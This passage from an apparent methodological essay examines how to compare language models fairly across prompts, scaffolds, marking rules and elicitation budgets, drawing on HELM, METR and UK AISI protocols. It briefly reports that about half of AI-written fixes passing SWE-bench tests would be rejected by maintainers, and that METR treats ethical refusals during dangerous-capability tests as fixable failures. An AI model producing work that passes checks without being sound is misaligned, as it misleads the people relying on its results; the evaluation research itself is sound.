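Model A gives 6 wrong answers and model B gives 40, so model A is better for someone who will act on every answer. Model B is better for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible and can easily discard the wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than about 18% as much harm as a correct answer does good, model A is more useful overall.

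Which model is more capable, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, depends on how model A would do if it attempted the 40 items it skipped. It would score 94% if it succeeded on all of them and 54% if it succeeded on none, and it needs only 6 successes to match model B. If it skipped items because of a cautious refusal policy, and they were no harder than the rest, it would probably succeed on many more than 6.

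A model's accuracy on the items it attempted can be misleading if it skipped the hard ones. Suppose that model A attempted 60 of 100 items and got 54 right, or 90%, while model B attempted all 100 and got 60 right. If B got 57 of the 60 shared items right and only 3 of the other 40, it leads on the shared items by 95% to 90%, and its overall rate is lower only because it also attempted the hard items. If B instead got 36 of the shared items right and 24 of the others, A leads on the shared items by 90% to 60%. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers of a report that gives only totals can't distinguish them.

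Comparing the models on items both attempted is a useful check, but it still favours model A if the items it attempted happened to suit it. It is better to find conditions in which model A attempts the rest. Harding and Sharadin's protocol can't do this by discarding outputs, because "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" both fail its test for trying, although the first may reflect ignorance and the second a policy.

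How readily a model answers may be a stable trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured several such traits, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in performance.

Searching for the conditions under which each model performs best can make the problem worse. Telling a model to answer only when certain may raise its success rate on the items it attempts without improving its ability, and a tester who looks for the highest such rate will tend to choose that instruction. Requiring each model to attempt a minimum share of items would limit the effect, and so would counting every skipped item as wrong when choosing the prompt.

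## Four standards for a fair comparison

Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions where it does best. Evaluators use at least three other standards of fairness, each suited to a different question. In the table, S(m, c) is the score of model m under conditions c.

| Standard | What the tester compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | S(A, c) with S(B, c), for one c chosen in advance | Which model does better in this setting? |
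| Best conditions | The highest S(A, c) with the highest S(B, c), over all the conditions tried | Which model can do more when someone works to get the most out of it? |
| Equal resources | The highest score each model reaches within the same budget, either for the search or for running the model | Which model does more for a given amount of effort or money? |
| Conditions of use | S(A, a) with S(B, b), where a and b are the conditions that users of A and B actually get | Which model does better for its users at present? |

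The standards can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Here are invented scores for two models under three sets of conditions:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 62 | 66 | 58 | 66 | 62 |

If both models get the same conditions, A wins under conditions 1 and 3, and B wins under condition 2. A has the higher best score, and B has the higher average. Suppose condition 1 has a model answer every question 30 times and takes a vote, which exceeds the tester's budget. The best score within budget is then 60 for A and 66 for B. If A's users get condition 3 and B's users get condition 2, B also scores higher in actual use, again by 66 to 60. The makers of either model could truthfully advertise that theirs won.

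One response is to publish several summaries. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, reports each model's best and average scores over several prompts, along with a combined score. Readers still have to know which score matters for their decision.

### The same conditions for every model

HELM, a benchmark project at Stanford University, made the best-known case for identical conditions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the average model had previously been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and that some prominent models had no test in common. They ran 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts, normally containing five worked examples, and raised the average to 96%.

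They refused to tailor prompts for two reasons. They wanted to compare language models, not systems built around a model for one task, so they had to fit every model to a task in the same way. They also regarded prompts as user behaviour. In their view, a model should respond well to plain requests without "model-specific incantations", and a benchmark with simple prompts encourages developers to build such models. They accepted that more sophisticated prompts would raise scores and might lead to different findings.

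Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) make a more practical argument in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They maintain the Inspect evaluations repository, a public collection of more than 70 tests, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They explain that the best prompts and scaffolds differ between models and that there are too many to try them all. For consistency, they chose "unelicited" responses, meaning that they don't adjust the prompt or scaffold to improve a model's score. They concede that a plain prompt may still happen to favour some models.

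HELM's own results show how much a shared format can favour one model. Liang and colleagues gave six models the multiple-choice questions of a benchmark called OpenBookQA in three formats. In one, the model saw all the answer choices and picked a letter. In another, the software showed the model each choice separately and selected the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The last format also corrected for how probable each choice was without the question. Two of the models, Meta's OPT and an early Anthropic model, scored as follows:

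| Format | OPT | Anthropic-LM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices together | 30.9% | 69.6% | 38.7 points to Anthropic-LM |
| Each choice separately | 44.6% | 44.4% | 0.2 points to OPT |
| Each choice separately, corrected | 58.6% | 55.8% | 2.8 points to OPT |

The two models score about the same under one shared format and almost 40 points apart under another. If each model gets its best format, Anthropic-LM leads by 11 points. Liang and colleagues wrote that this raised fundamental questions about the sense in which uniform conditions are fair. They also admitted that they tested one model, T0++, with five worked examples, although its developers had designed it to work with none.

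A prompt developed on one model can also help others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts that software had tuned for one model on chess puzzles and gave them unchanged to other models. Compared with the untuned prompt, the tuned prompt improved results in 31 of 49 pairings, worsened them in 16 and made no difference in two. A tester who uses one developer's preferred prompt for every model will therefore often raise the rivals' scores too, but will sometimes lower them.

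Defenders of standardisation can reply that testers can follow the same rule without using the same prompt. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open standard with two formats for multiple-choice questions. Larger models are given the choices and answer in the usual way. Smaller models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, and often can't handle lettered choices, are given a text to complete instead. Liang and colleagues recommended that developers declare how others should test their models. T0++ would then have been tested without worked examples, though a developer could also declare whatever conditions give its model the best score.

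Keeping conditions identical became harder once some models began to reason at length before answering. For *HELM Arabic*, a later HELM leaderboard, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) gave no model any worked examples and switched off reasoning wherever it was optional. They excluded models whose reasoning they couldn't switch off. The remaining models had equal conditions, but readers learn nothing about the excluded ones and see some of the others tested without a feature that their users may rely on. Identical conditions can also be faulty, as when a bug in the first version left out the passages that some questions were about. HELM itself is unlikely to develop the policy further, because volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

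### The best conditions for each model

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities have a strong reason to search for the conditions in which each model performs best. If a plain prompt makes a model look poor at planning cyberattacks, and a criminal later writes a better prompt, the evaluation has failed. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Its methods include prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. The institute also asks its researchers to record failed attempts and to keep test material out of the search for better methods.

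METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, has described a full procedure. METR (2024) advises evaluators to improve the model's tools, scaffold and training on a set of practice tasks, to keep the version that scores highest, and only then to run the real test. They should sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix these even during the real test, or count the run as a success.
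- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the practice tasks but must let them stand in the real test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Evaluators may treat these either way.

METR called these recommendations informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

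METR in effect treats the resulting score as a lower bound. It has evaluators consider a safety margin for later improvements and declare that they know of no easy way to raise performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score.

This caution suits a safety assessment of one model better than a comparison of two. METR says, for example, that evaluators should not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the score. That makes sense if the main danger is underestimating a model. In a comparison, however, forgiving more of model A's failures than model B's favors A, so the same people should probably classify both models' failures without knowing which model produced them.

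Searching for the best conditions also favors whichever model gets the longest search. Suppose two models are equally good, and each model's scores across different prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten random prompts will score about 67.7 on average, and the best of a thousand about 76.2, so the model with the longer search will appear about 8.5 points better.

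Developers usually have the most time and know their own models best, so outside evaluators depend on them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against underestimating the model relied on OpenAI's assurances, including one that METR had not missed any elicitation technique. Even a dedicated search can miss good conditions. In the chess experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more accurate with a prompt tuned for another model, Jev 1.13, than with any of the prompts tuned for DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. Trying each model's best prompt on all the others is an easy precaution.

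The unequal search may not matter much to a safety evaluator, who mainly needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. If the final test uses fresh tasks, further search can only correct an underestimate. In a public ranking, a developer that thinks its model was ranked too low can publish better conditions for others to check, but this works less well for small developers and for models whose makers no longer work on them.

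### Equal resources for each model

A fixed budget removes the advantage of a longer search. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) comes close to this standard. It used two automatic methods of improving prompts, with a single "critic" model, and found that optimising prompts significantly changed the ranking of models. It recommends optimising prompts before comparing models to choose one for an application. UK AISI instead uses budgets to match its methods to the skills, knowledge and computing power of different malicious actors, since an amateur and a well-funded group may get very different results from the same model.

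Effort has no agreed unit, however. If testing one prompt costs $2 with model A and $50 with model B, a budget of $1,000 pays for 500 prompts on A and 20 on B. Giving both models 20 prompts instead would cost $40 for A and $1,000 for B. Equal hours of work would not be neutral either, because an engineer who has used A for a year will get more from an hour with A.

A tester could also measure effort in problems solved. METR's guidelines say evaluators may stop improving a model once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure on the practice tasks, even if new types of failure then emerge. METR intended this as a stopping rule for a single model, but a tester could apply it to every model in a comparison. The amount of work could still be very unequal, because one of the five problems might be a formatting error and another might take a month to fix.

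Even the same automatic procedure may not treat models equally, because a critic model might propose prompts that suit models similar to itself. *Optimization before Evaluation* acknowledges that it tried only one critic and didn't repeat its searches, so it's unclear how much the new rankings depend on the critic or on luck.

Another standard is to compare models that cost the same to build. Liang and colleagues observed that some models take vastly more resources to produce than others, and that their evaluation could be called unfair for this reason alone. Comparing models with equal training costs would help show which developer has the better methods, but it would be of little use to a customer, who doesn't pay for training directly.

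The lack of a universal unit matters less when a comparison is meant for a particular reader. A small company may be short of engineers' time, while one that handles millions of requests will care more about the price of each answer. A tester can set the budget in whichever resource is scarce and report how much of the others each model used. If the same model wins whether the budget is in dollars or in hours, the choice between those two units does not affect the ranking.

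### The conditions in which people use each model

Someone choosing between two products mostly wants to know how they will perform unmodified or after the usual adjustments. Harding and Sharadin note that a test with ecological validity for one use may lack it for others. Even standardised benchmarks are partly adapted to how people use models. For example, Mai and colleagues labelled the answer choices in HELM Arabic with Arabic letters because this better reflects how people use models in Arabic.

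Some leaderboards give each way of running a model its own entry. Arena's *Leaderboard Overview*, which ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare their answers, has listed Claude Opus 4.6 once with extended thinking and once without. In one snapshot from 2026, the version without extended thinking ranked first overall and the version with it ranked third. Each version ranked above the other in four of the eight columns. Separate entries show these differences, which a single rank would hide, and let buyers look up the version they intend to use.

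Test scores can also be a poor measure of usefulness, whatever the test settings. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents. If that share varies between models, the model that passes more tests may not be the one that helps programmers more.

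Conditions of use change with every product release. A company can alter the hidden instructions, the filters or the default amount of reasoning overnight, and earlier comparisons then no longer describe the current product. Liang and colleagues had this problem in 2022 with models that they could reach only through commercial services. They recorded the version and time of their queries and assumed that the models stayed the same during the tests. A result tied to a date can still be useful if someone repeats the test often enough.

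Users of the same model also don't all get the same conditions. In the invented example, B scored higher in use because all its users got condition 2. If only a fifth of them get condition 2 and the rest get condition 3, B's average is 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 58 = 59.6, and A is ahead with 60. This kind of comparison therefore needs data on how people use each model, and companies rarely publish that in detail.

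### Varying the conditions instead of matching them

Many evaluations mix these standards. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR ran most models in one common scaffold but modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of METR's researchers accepted that some features of its benchmarks will inevitably favour or disfavour particular models.

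Psychologists who study animals have long had a more severe form of the same problem. In *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, Bitterman (1975) asked how an experimenter could make rats and fish equally hungry, or tell whether a food pellet is worth as much to a rat as a worm is to a goldfish. Nobody knew how, so Bitterman proposed varying the conditions systematically and checking whether the difference between the species persisted.

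One of the examples concerns what animals do when rewards stop. Rats rewarded on a random half of trials typically keep responding longer than rats rewarded every time. In an experiment with African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, the result was the opposite. A difference in hunger between the fish and the rats could have explained this, so the researchers had kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. In both groups, the fish that had always been rewarded persisted longer, so hunger probably doesn't explain the difference from rats. Experimenters could test other explanations the same way, such as how attractive the reward was or how much effort the response took. Psychologists still teach the method (e.g. Abramson, 2023, *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*).

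A tester cannot make a prompt equally clear to two language models, but can easily try several prompts. HELM did this on a small scale by testing OpenBookQA in three formats. Anthropic-LM's large lead over OPT appears only when the prompt shows all the answer choices together. The results are therefore good evidence that Anthropic-LM handled that format better than OPT did, but much weaker evidence that it had more of the knowledge being tested.

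In the invented example, A's margin over B is 8 points under condition 1, −16 under condition 2 and 2 under condition 3, so neither model leads under every condition. Suppose B had scored 62, 45 and 55 instead. A would then lead under all three conditions and therefore also have the higher best score. But if A's users got condition 2 and B's users got condition 1, B would still win in use, by 62 to 50. Equal running budgets could also reverse the order if A were so expensive that its budget covered only condition 2.

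Bitterman admitted that systematic variation takes a lot of work, because conditions can interact and the experimenter has to consider combinations of them. Five prompts, four temperatures, three scaffolds and three budgets make 180 combinations for each model. In practice, researchers test only a sample of the combinations, which Bitterman warned may be too small. Consistent results from related tests can reduce the work. If two effects seem to have the same cause and goldfish lack one of them, it takes less evidence to show that they lack the other. Similarly, a tester who has found a model weak at several kinds of arithmetic might need fewer trials to conclude that it is weak at a related kind.

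Bitterman also insisted that an effect must appear reliably in one species before its absence in another means much. Rats sometimes find it easier to reverse a learned choice after a lot of extra practice, but more often than not this effect fails to appear even in rats. Its absence in two experiments with fish therefore meant little. Similarly, if one model solves a problem with three prompts out of twenty, another model's failure with two prompts is very little evidence of which is more capable.

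## Choosing prompts for each model

The prompt is usually the easiest test condition to vary. Prompts differ in wording, in whether they include worked examples, in the answer format they request and in whether they ask for written reasoning. Any of these differences can raise or lower scores, but they change the models' ranking only if they affect some models more than others. A prompt that adds five points to every model's score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged.

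*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear interaction on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Mathstral is a small model specialised in step-by-step mathematics, while Llama 3.1 8B is a general-purpose model of similar size.

| Prompt on GSM8K | Mathstral | Llama 3.1 8B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples, then the problem | 74.2% | 79.3% | Llama |
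| The problem alone | 83.8% | 67.3% | Mathstral |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 81.4% | Mathstral |

Removing the examples raised Mathstral's score by 9.6 points and lowered Llama's by 12. Without examples, Llama sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. On one problem about mixed drinks, it began with the wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15, and then went back to 16. Pushkin and colleagues think that Mathstral already reasons well in its own style, and that the examples interfere with that by imposing another one. A third model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored higher than both under all three prompts.

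Worked examples also show a model how to format its answer. One of the marking rules looked for the final number after four hash signs, as in the benchmark's own solutions. By this rule, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one example in the prompt and 81.1% with sixteen. When the researchers instead prompted for the final number alone, it scored 86.9% with one example and 84.5% with sixteen, so the extra examples had taught it to use the hash signs but had not improved its mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise concludes that, for recent strong models, worked examples mainly align the output format.

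Wording tends to matter less than examples, at least if the prompt is tidy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, and averaged the effects over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful kind of typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. Padding the prompt with stray characters lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point but Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21.

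A single change of this sort altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But one swap between near-equals is enough to alter a ranking, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some of the swaps are probably due to chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a better idea of the size of the problem. It tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. A model's overall score typically varied by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, and the rankings agreed with an average tau of 0.68. Some models moved by as many as seven places, but these moves were mostly in the crowded middle of the table, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart.

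### Asking for an answer without reasoning

Testers often measure the benefit of written reasoning by comparing a prompt that asks for it with one that asks for only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models reason in writing even when the prompt tells them not to. They tested 29 open models on three benchmarks with 24 prompt templates. On the two mathematics benchmarks, 43% of the replies to "answer only" prompts were longer than 16 tokens, and most of those contained real reasoning steps.

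To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher when asked to reason than when asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. In about one in five pairs of open models, the choice between these two baselines changed which model gained more from reasoning.

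The same problem can make examples in the prompt look harmful. On GSM8K, adding five examples with bare answers lowered the average score by 5.7 points when the prompt only requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.9 points when the researchers forced one. When a direct answer was only requested, the models often reasoned anyway, and the examples nearly stopped them from doing so, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. An instruction to answer directly therefore doesn't put two models under the same conditions if only one follows it. Forcing a direct answer may not be possible, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

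### Three experiments on rankings

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven of HELM's general and medical benchmarks with five prompting methods:

- HELM's own prompt, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning.
- The same instruction in the template of DSPy, a software framework for building prompts.
- The DSPy template with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
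- BFRS, an optimiser that collects the model's own successful answers to training questions, inserts random sets of them as examples, and keeps the set that scores best on separate validation questions.
- MIPROv2, an optimiser that also has a language model propose new instructions, and uses the results so far to decide which combination of instructions and examples to try next.

Choosing the best method for each model raised its average score by about six points. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the models to reason. Averaged over models and benchmarks, HELM's prompt scored 60.5%, the DSPy template 61.4%, the template with reasoning 66.2%, and the optimisers' prompts 66.3%.

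| Average over seven benchmarks | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 70.9% | 64.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 57.2% | 47.8% |
| With a request for reasoning | 72.7% | 69.4% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| Best of the five methods | 73.2% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 60.4% |

The gains were uneven. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before answering, gained 2.3 points, while Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. Even so, the six averages are in the same order in every row.

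The rankings did shift on five of the seven individual benchmarks. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash led GPT-4o by 84.0% to 81.1% with HELM's prompt, but GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 83.1% with the request for reasoning. The margins of error overlap only for the first pair of scores, so GPT-4o's lead is clear, while Gemini's may be due to chance. Two other shifts were not clear reversals either. On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini went from leading Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points to trailing it by 0.6, which is effectively a tie. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the same two models swapped places, but their margins of error overlapped with both prompts.

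*Optimization before Evaluation* reports larger changes. Its researchers compared five anonymous models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal datasets from the software company SAP. In their first method, a critic model (GPT-4o) read the answers and suggested new instructions, and the software kept a suggestion only if it raised the score on validation questions. Averaged over the eight datasets, tau between the rankings before and after optimization was 0.23, so roughly six of the ten pairs of models kept their order. A second method, which also chose worked examples, gave a mean tau of 0.36 on the public datasets.

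These figures are low partly because the models started close together. On GSM8K, all five scored between 80.7% and 85.0% before optimisation. The test had 300 questions, so each score had a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.2 points, and the original order meant little. On a dataset of database queries, one model rose from fourth place to first, but the test had only 56 questions, the whole dataset, and the prompt search had used 54 of them.

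Optimisation sometimes lowered scores. With optimised examples, one model fell from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K and another from 97.4% to 85.4% on OpenBookQA. In one case on MMLU, the new prompt didn't make clear that the examples were only examples, so the model answered all of them before the real question, and the marking rule took the first answer in the reply. Some of the gains also came from how replies were marked. On a GSM8K problem about trees, a model correctly answered that "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", but the marking software used the last number in the reply and marked the answer wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end.

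Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, simulated what a single developer could gain by choosing a favourable prompt, which neither of the experiments above measures. They studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort them by meaning. The main leaderboard for such models, MTEB, lets developers supply their own prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small models on 11 datasets with about 40 plausible prompts each, then gave one model its best prompt on every dataset and left its rivals with their default prompts.

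In the main result, a model called bge-large rose from fifth place to third. That seems to overstate the effect, because its average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90 when the researchers redrew the datasets and prompts at random 1,000 times. The smaller bge-small improved more, from 5.58 to 4.24, and the top three models kept their places. Every model could reach first place or very near it, but only if its rivals got their worst prompts. A developer on a public leaderboard can't choose its rivals' prompts, but someone who runs all the models for a paper can.

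Some default prompts were odd choices. The bge models used "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages" for every task, including judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. In such cases, a better prompt corrects an unfairly low score. But for most of the six models, the reported score was above the median score across the 40 prompts, as one would expect if developers tended to keep the prompt that worked best.

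### How much of the effect comes from marking

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under conventional scoring and half a point when the language model judged the answers.

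Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on the same scale as tau. Among four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Human annotators checked 600 answers per benchmark and largely agreed with the judge. A model judge isn't always necessary, since a program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well on a mathematics benchmark.

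This is strong evidence about paraphrases and formatting. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, though, the conventional method compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options instead of marking the answers it wrote. That is a different way of asking the question, so the results aren't purely a matter of marking.

Some sensitivity to the prompt remains even with better marking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation among the same four models was only 0.50 with the judge. In the human check on that benchmark, just 52% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Many of these changes in verdict cancel out in an average, so they affect individual answers more than total scores.

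The effects of prompt changes that alter how a model works out its answer also persist under lenient marking. Pushkin and colleagues found Llama ahead of Mathstral with eight examples under both strict and lenient marking. Ariel and colleagues found that their reversals held when they accepted correct answers in the wrong format. A tester who has fixed the marking can therefore worry less about synonyms, but must still consider examples and requests for reasoning.

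When a model judges the answers, the wording of its prompt can also affect the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded a judge's instructions in five ways and had it assess four models. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the average tau between the resulting rankings was only 0.18, and one model ranged from first place to last. Each ranking was based on 100 answers, so close scores may explain part of the variation. By contrast, Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judge models. *JudgeSense* (2026) recommends measuring how sensitive a judge is before relying on it, which seems wise given how much these results differ.

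### One prompt, many prompts or a separate search

The simplest procedure is to use one fixed prompt for every model, as HELM does to compare models rather than systems built around them. The tester writes the prompt before seeing any results, uses a few practice questions to check that the marking accepts every correct form of answer, runs all the models, and publishes the prompt with the scores. This takes little work and leaves little room for favouritism, but the choice of prompt can decide the result, as it would for Mathstral and Llama.

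Another procedure is to average over many prompts, as *State of What Art?* (2024) recommended. The tester collects perhaps 20 prompts that users might plausibly write, checks that they all describe the same task, and runs every model with every prompt. The report should give each model's average and spread, and the number of prompts on which it leads. Running everything 20 times takes a lot of compute, and *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) shows how to estimate the distribution of scores from fewer runs. The tester can also draw one prompt at random for each question and use it for all the models. This estimates the average from a single run per model but reveals little about the spread.

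The mix of prompts then affects which model leads. Suppose half the prompts in a pool include eight worked examples and half contain only the problem, and that Mathstral and Llama score as in the table above. Mathstral leads on average by 79.0% to 73.3%. If nine in ten prompts include examples, Llama leads by 78.1% to 75.2%. Reporting the two groups separately is clearer than combining them in a single average.

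The third procedure is to search for a good prompt for each model, since good prompts often don't transfer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that different models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. A fair search could run as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into a development set and a test set. Keep the test set away from the optimiser and from anyone who writes prompts.
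2. Divide the development set into training questions, which can supply worked examples, and validation questions for scoring candidate prompts.
3. Fix the optimiser, the starting prompt, the critic model and the number of trials, and use the same ones for every model. Aali and colleagues allowed 16 trials with one optimiser and 13 with the other, and no search cost them more than $10.
4. Run the search for each model and choose a prompt by its validation score. Include the starting prompt among the candidates, in case the search finds nothing better.
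5. Freeze the chosen prompts. From this point on, nobody changes them, even to fix an obvious flaw.
6. Run each model on the test set once with its frozen prompt and once with the starting prompt, and report both scores even if the search made things worse.

Repeating the search from different random starts would show how much the result depends on luck. Neither of the two optimisation experiments did this.

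Step 4 is less reliable than it looks. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, scored 20 prompts on repeated samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, no prompt came first in more than three samples out of five. For one model on MMLU, five samples produced five different winners. The bad prompts were easy to identify, and most changes in rank were among prompts of similar quality, so choosing the wrong one may lower a model's score only slightly.

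Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound,

lower bound = average score − z × σ/√K

where K is the number of samples, σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across them, and z sets the penalty for inconsistency. With z = 1 and samples of 50 GSM8K problems, this raised one model's score on held-out samples from 22.8% to 31.2%. Elsewhere it made little difference or slightly lowered scores.

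### The error from reporting the best score

The separate test set is needed because the winning prompt's score is usually too high. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 70%, and scores each on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

Chance will push some of the ten scores above 70% and others below. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value. A tester who reports that score will therefore report about 75% for a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The extra five points or so come from chance, so the winning prompt would average 70% on 200 new questions.

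If all ten prompts are tested on the same 200 questions, their errors are correlated, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers all ten scores together. If the scores have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, it falls from 5 points to 2.5.

Reporting the best of several scores distorts a comparison most when only one developer does it. If one developer reports the best of ten test scores and another reports a single score, two equally good models will seem 2.5 to 5 points apart. If both report the best of ten, most of the excess cancels out, but some remains if one model's scores vary more from prompt to prompt.

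Aali and colleagues kept their optimisers away from the test questions but then picked the best of the five methods by test score, which inflates their six-point gain. The inflation can't be much, because asking for reasoning alone gained 5.7 points without any such selection. The developer in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's simulation chose among about 40 prompts by test score. If 40 prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed their true score by 2.16 standard errors on average. A leaderboard could avoid this inflation by letting developers submit their own prompts and scoring those prompts on hidden questions.

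## Scaffolds and how they change model rankings

When a model performs a task over many steps, such as repairing a program, the scaffold determines its input beyond the first prompt. Public rankings rarely control for the scaffold. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), leaderboards for coding agents rank entries by model name, even though entries may use different scaffolds or not disclose them. On one test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another.

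### What a scaffold does during a run

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures: one builds the model's context, one carries out its actions and one decides when to stop. A run repeats these steps:

1. The scaffold assembles the text that the model will read, which includes instructions, descriptions of the tools and some or all of the history so far.
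2. The model replies, usually with an action such as a command to run.
3. The scaffold carries out the action, collects the result and updates the history, the files and the remaining budget.
4. The scaffold either ends the run or returns to step 1.

Long runs produce more history than a model can read at once, so many scaffolds trim or summarise it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a coding scaffold with and without two features. One shortened old tool results as the context filled up, and the other responded when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the two features raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same features, unchanged, also helped three other models.

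Step 3 determines what information a model gets when something goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a task in which the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. In two scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen, it started an image editor with a script that never closed the program, so the command never finished. PI sets no time limit on commands, and the run waited until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi K3 then worked out what was wrong with its script, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The failure in PI is therefore not evidence that Kimi K3 can't recover from such a mistake, because in PI it got no sign that anything had gone wrong.

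### Which part of a score can reverse a ranking

Wang and colleagues split the score of a model in a scaffold, on one run, into five parts:

score = mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run error

The mean is the average over all models, scaffolds and runs. The model effect is a model's average over all scaffolds minus the mean, and the scaffold effect is a scaffold's average over all models minus the mean. The interaction is the average for a particular model and scaffold pairing minus the sum of the mean, the model effect and the scaffold effect. The error is the result of one run minus the pairing's average.

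If models A and B run in the same scaffold, the mean and the scaffold effect are the same for both and cancel:

score of A − score of B = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + difference in errors

As with prompts, if models A and B run in the same scaffold, only the interaction between model and scaffold can make their true order differ from one scaffold to another, though run-to-run error can make the order appear to change. If A and B run in different scaffolds, the scaffold effect no longer cancels and can also put the weaker model ahead.

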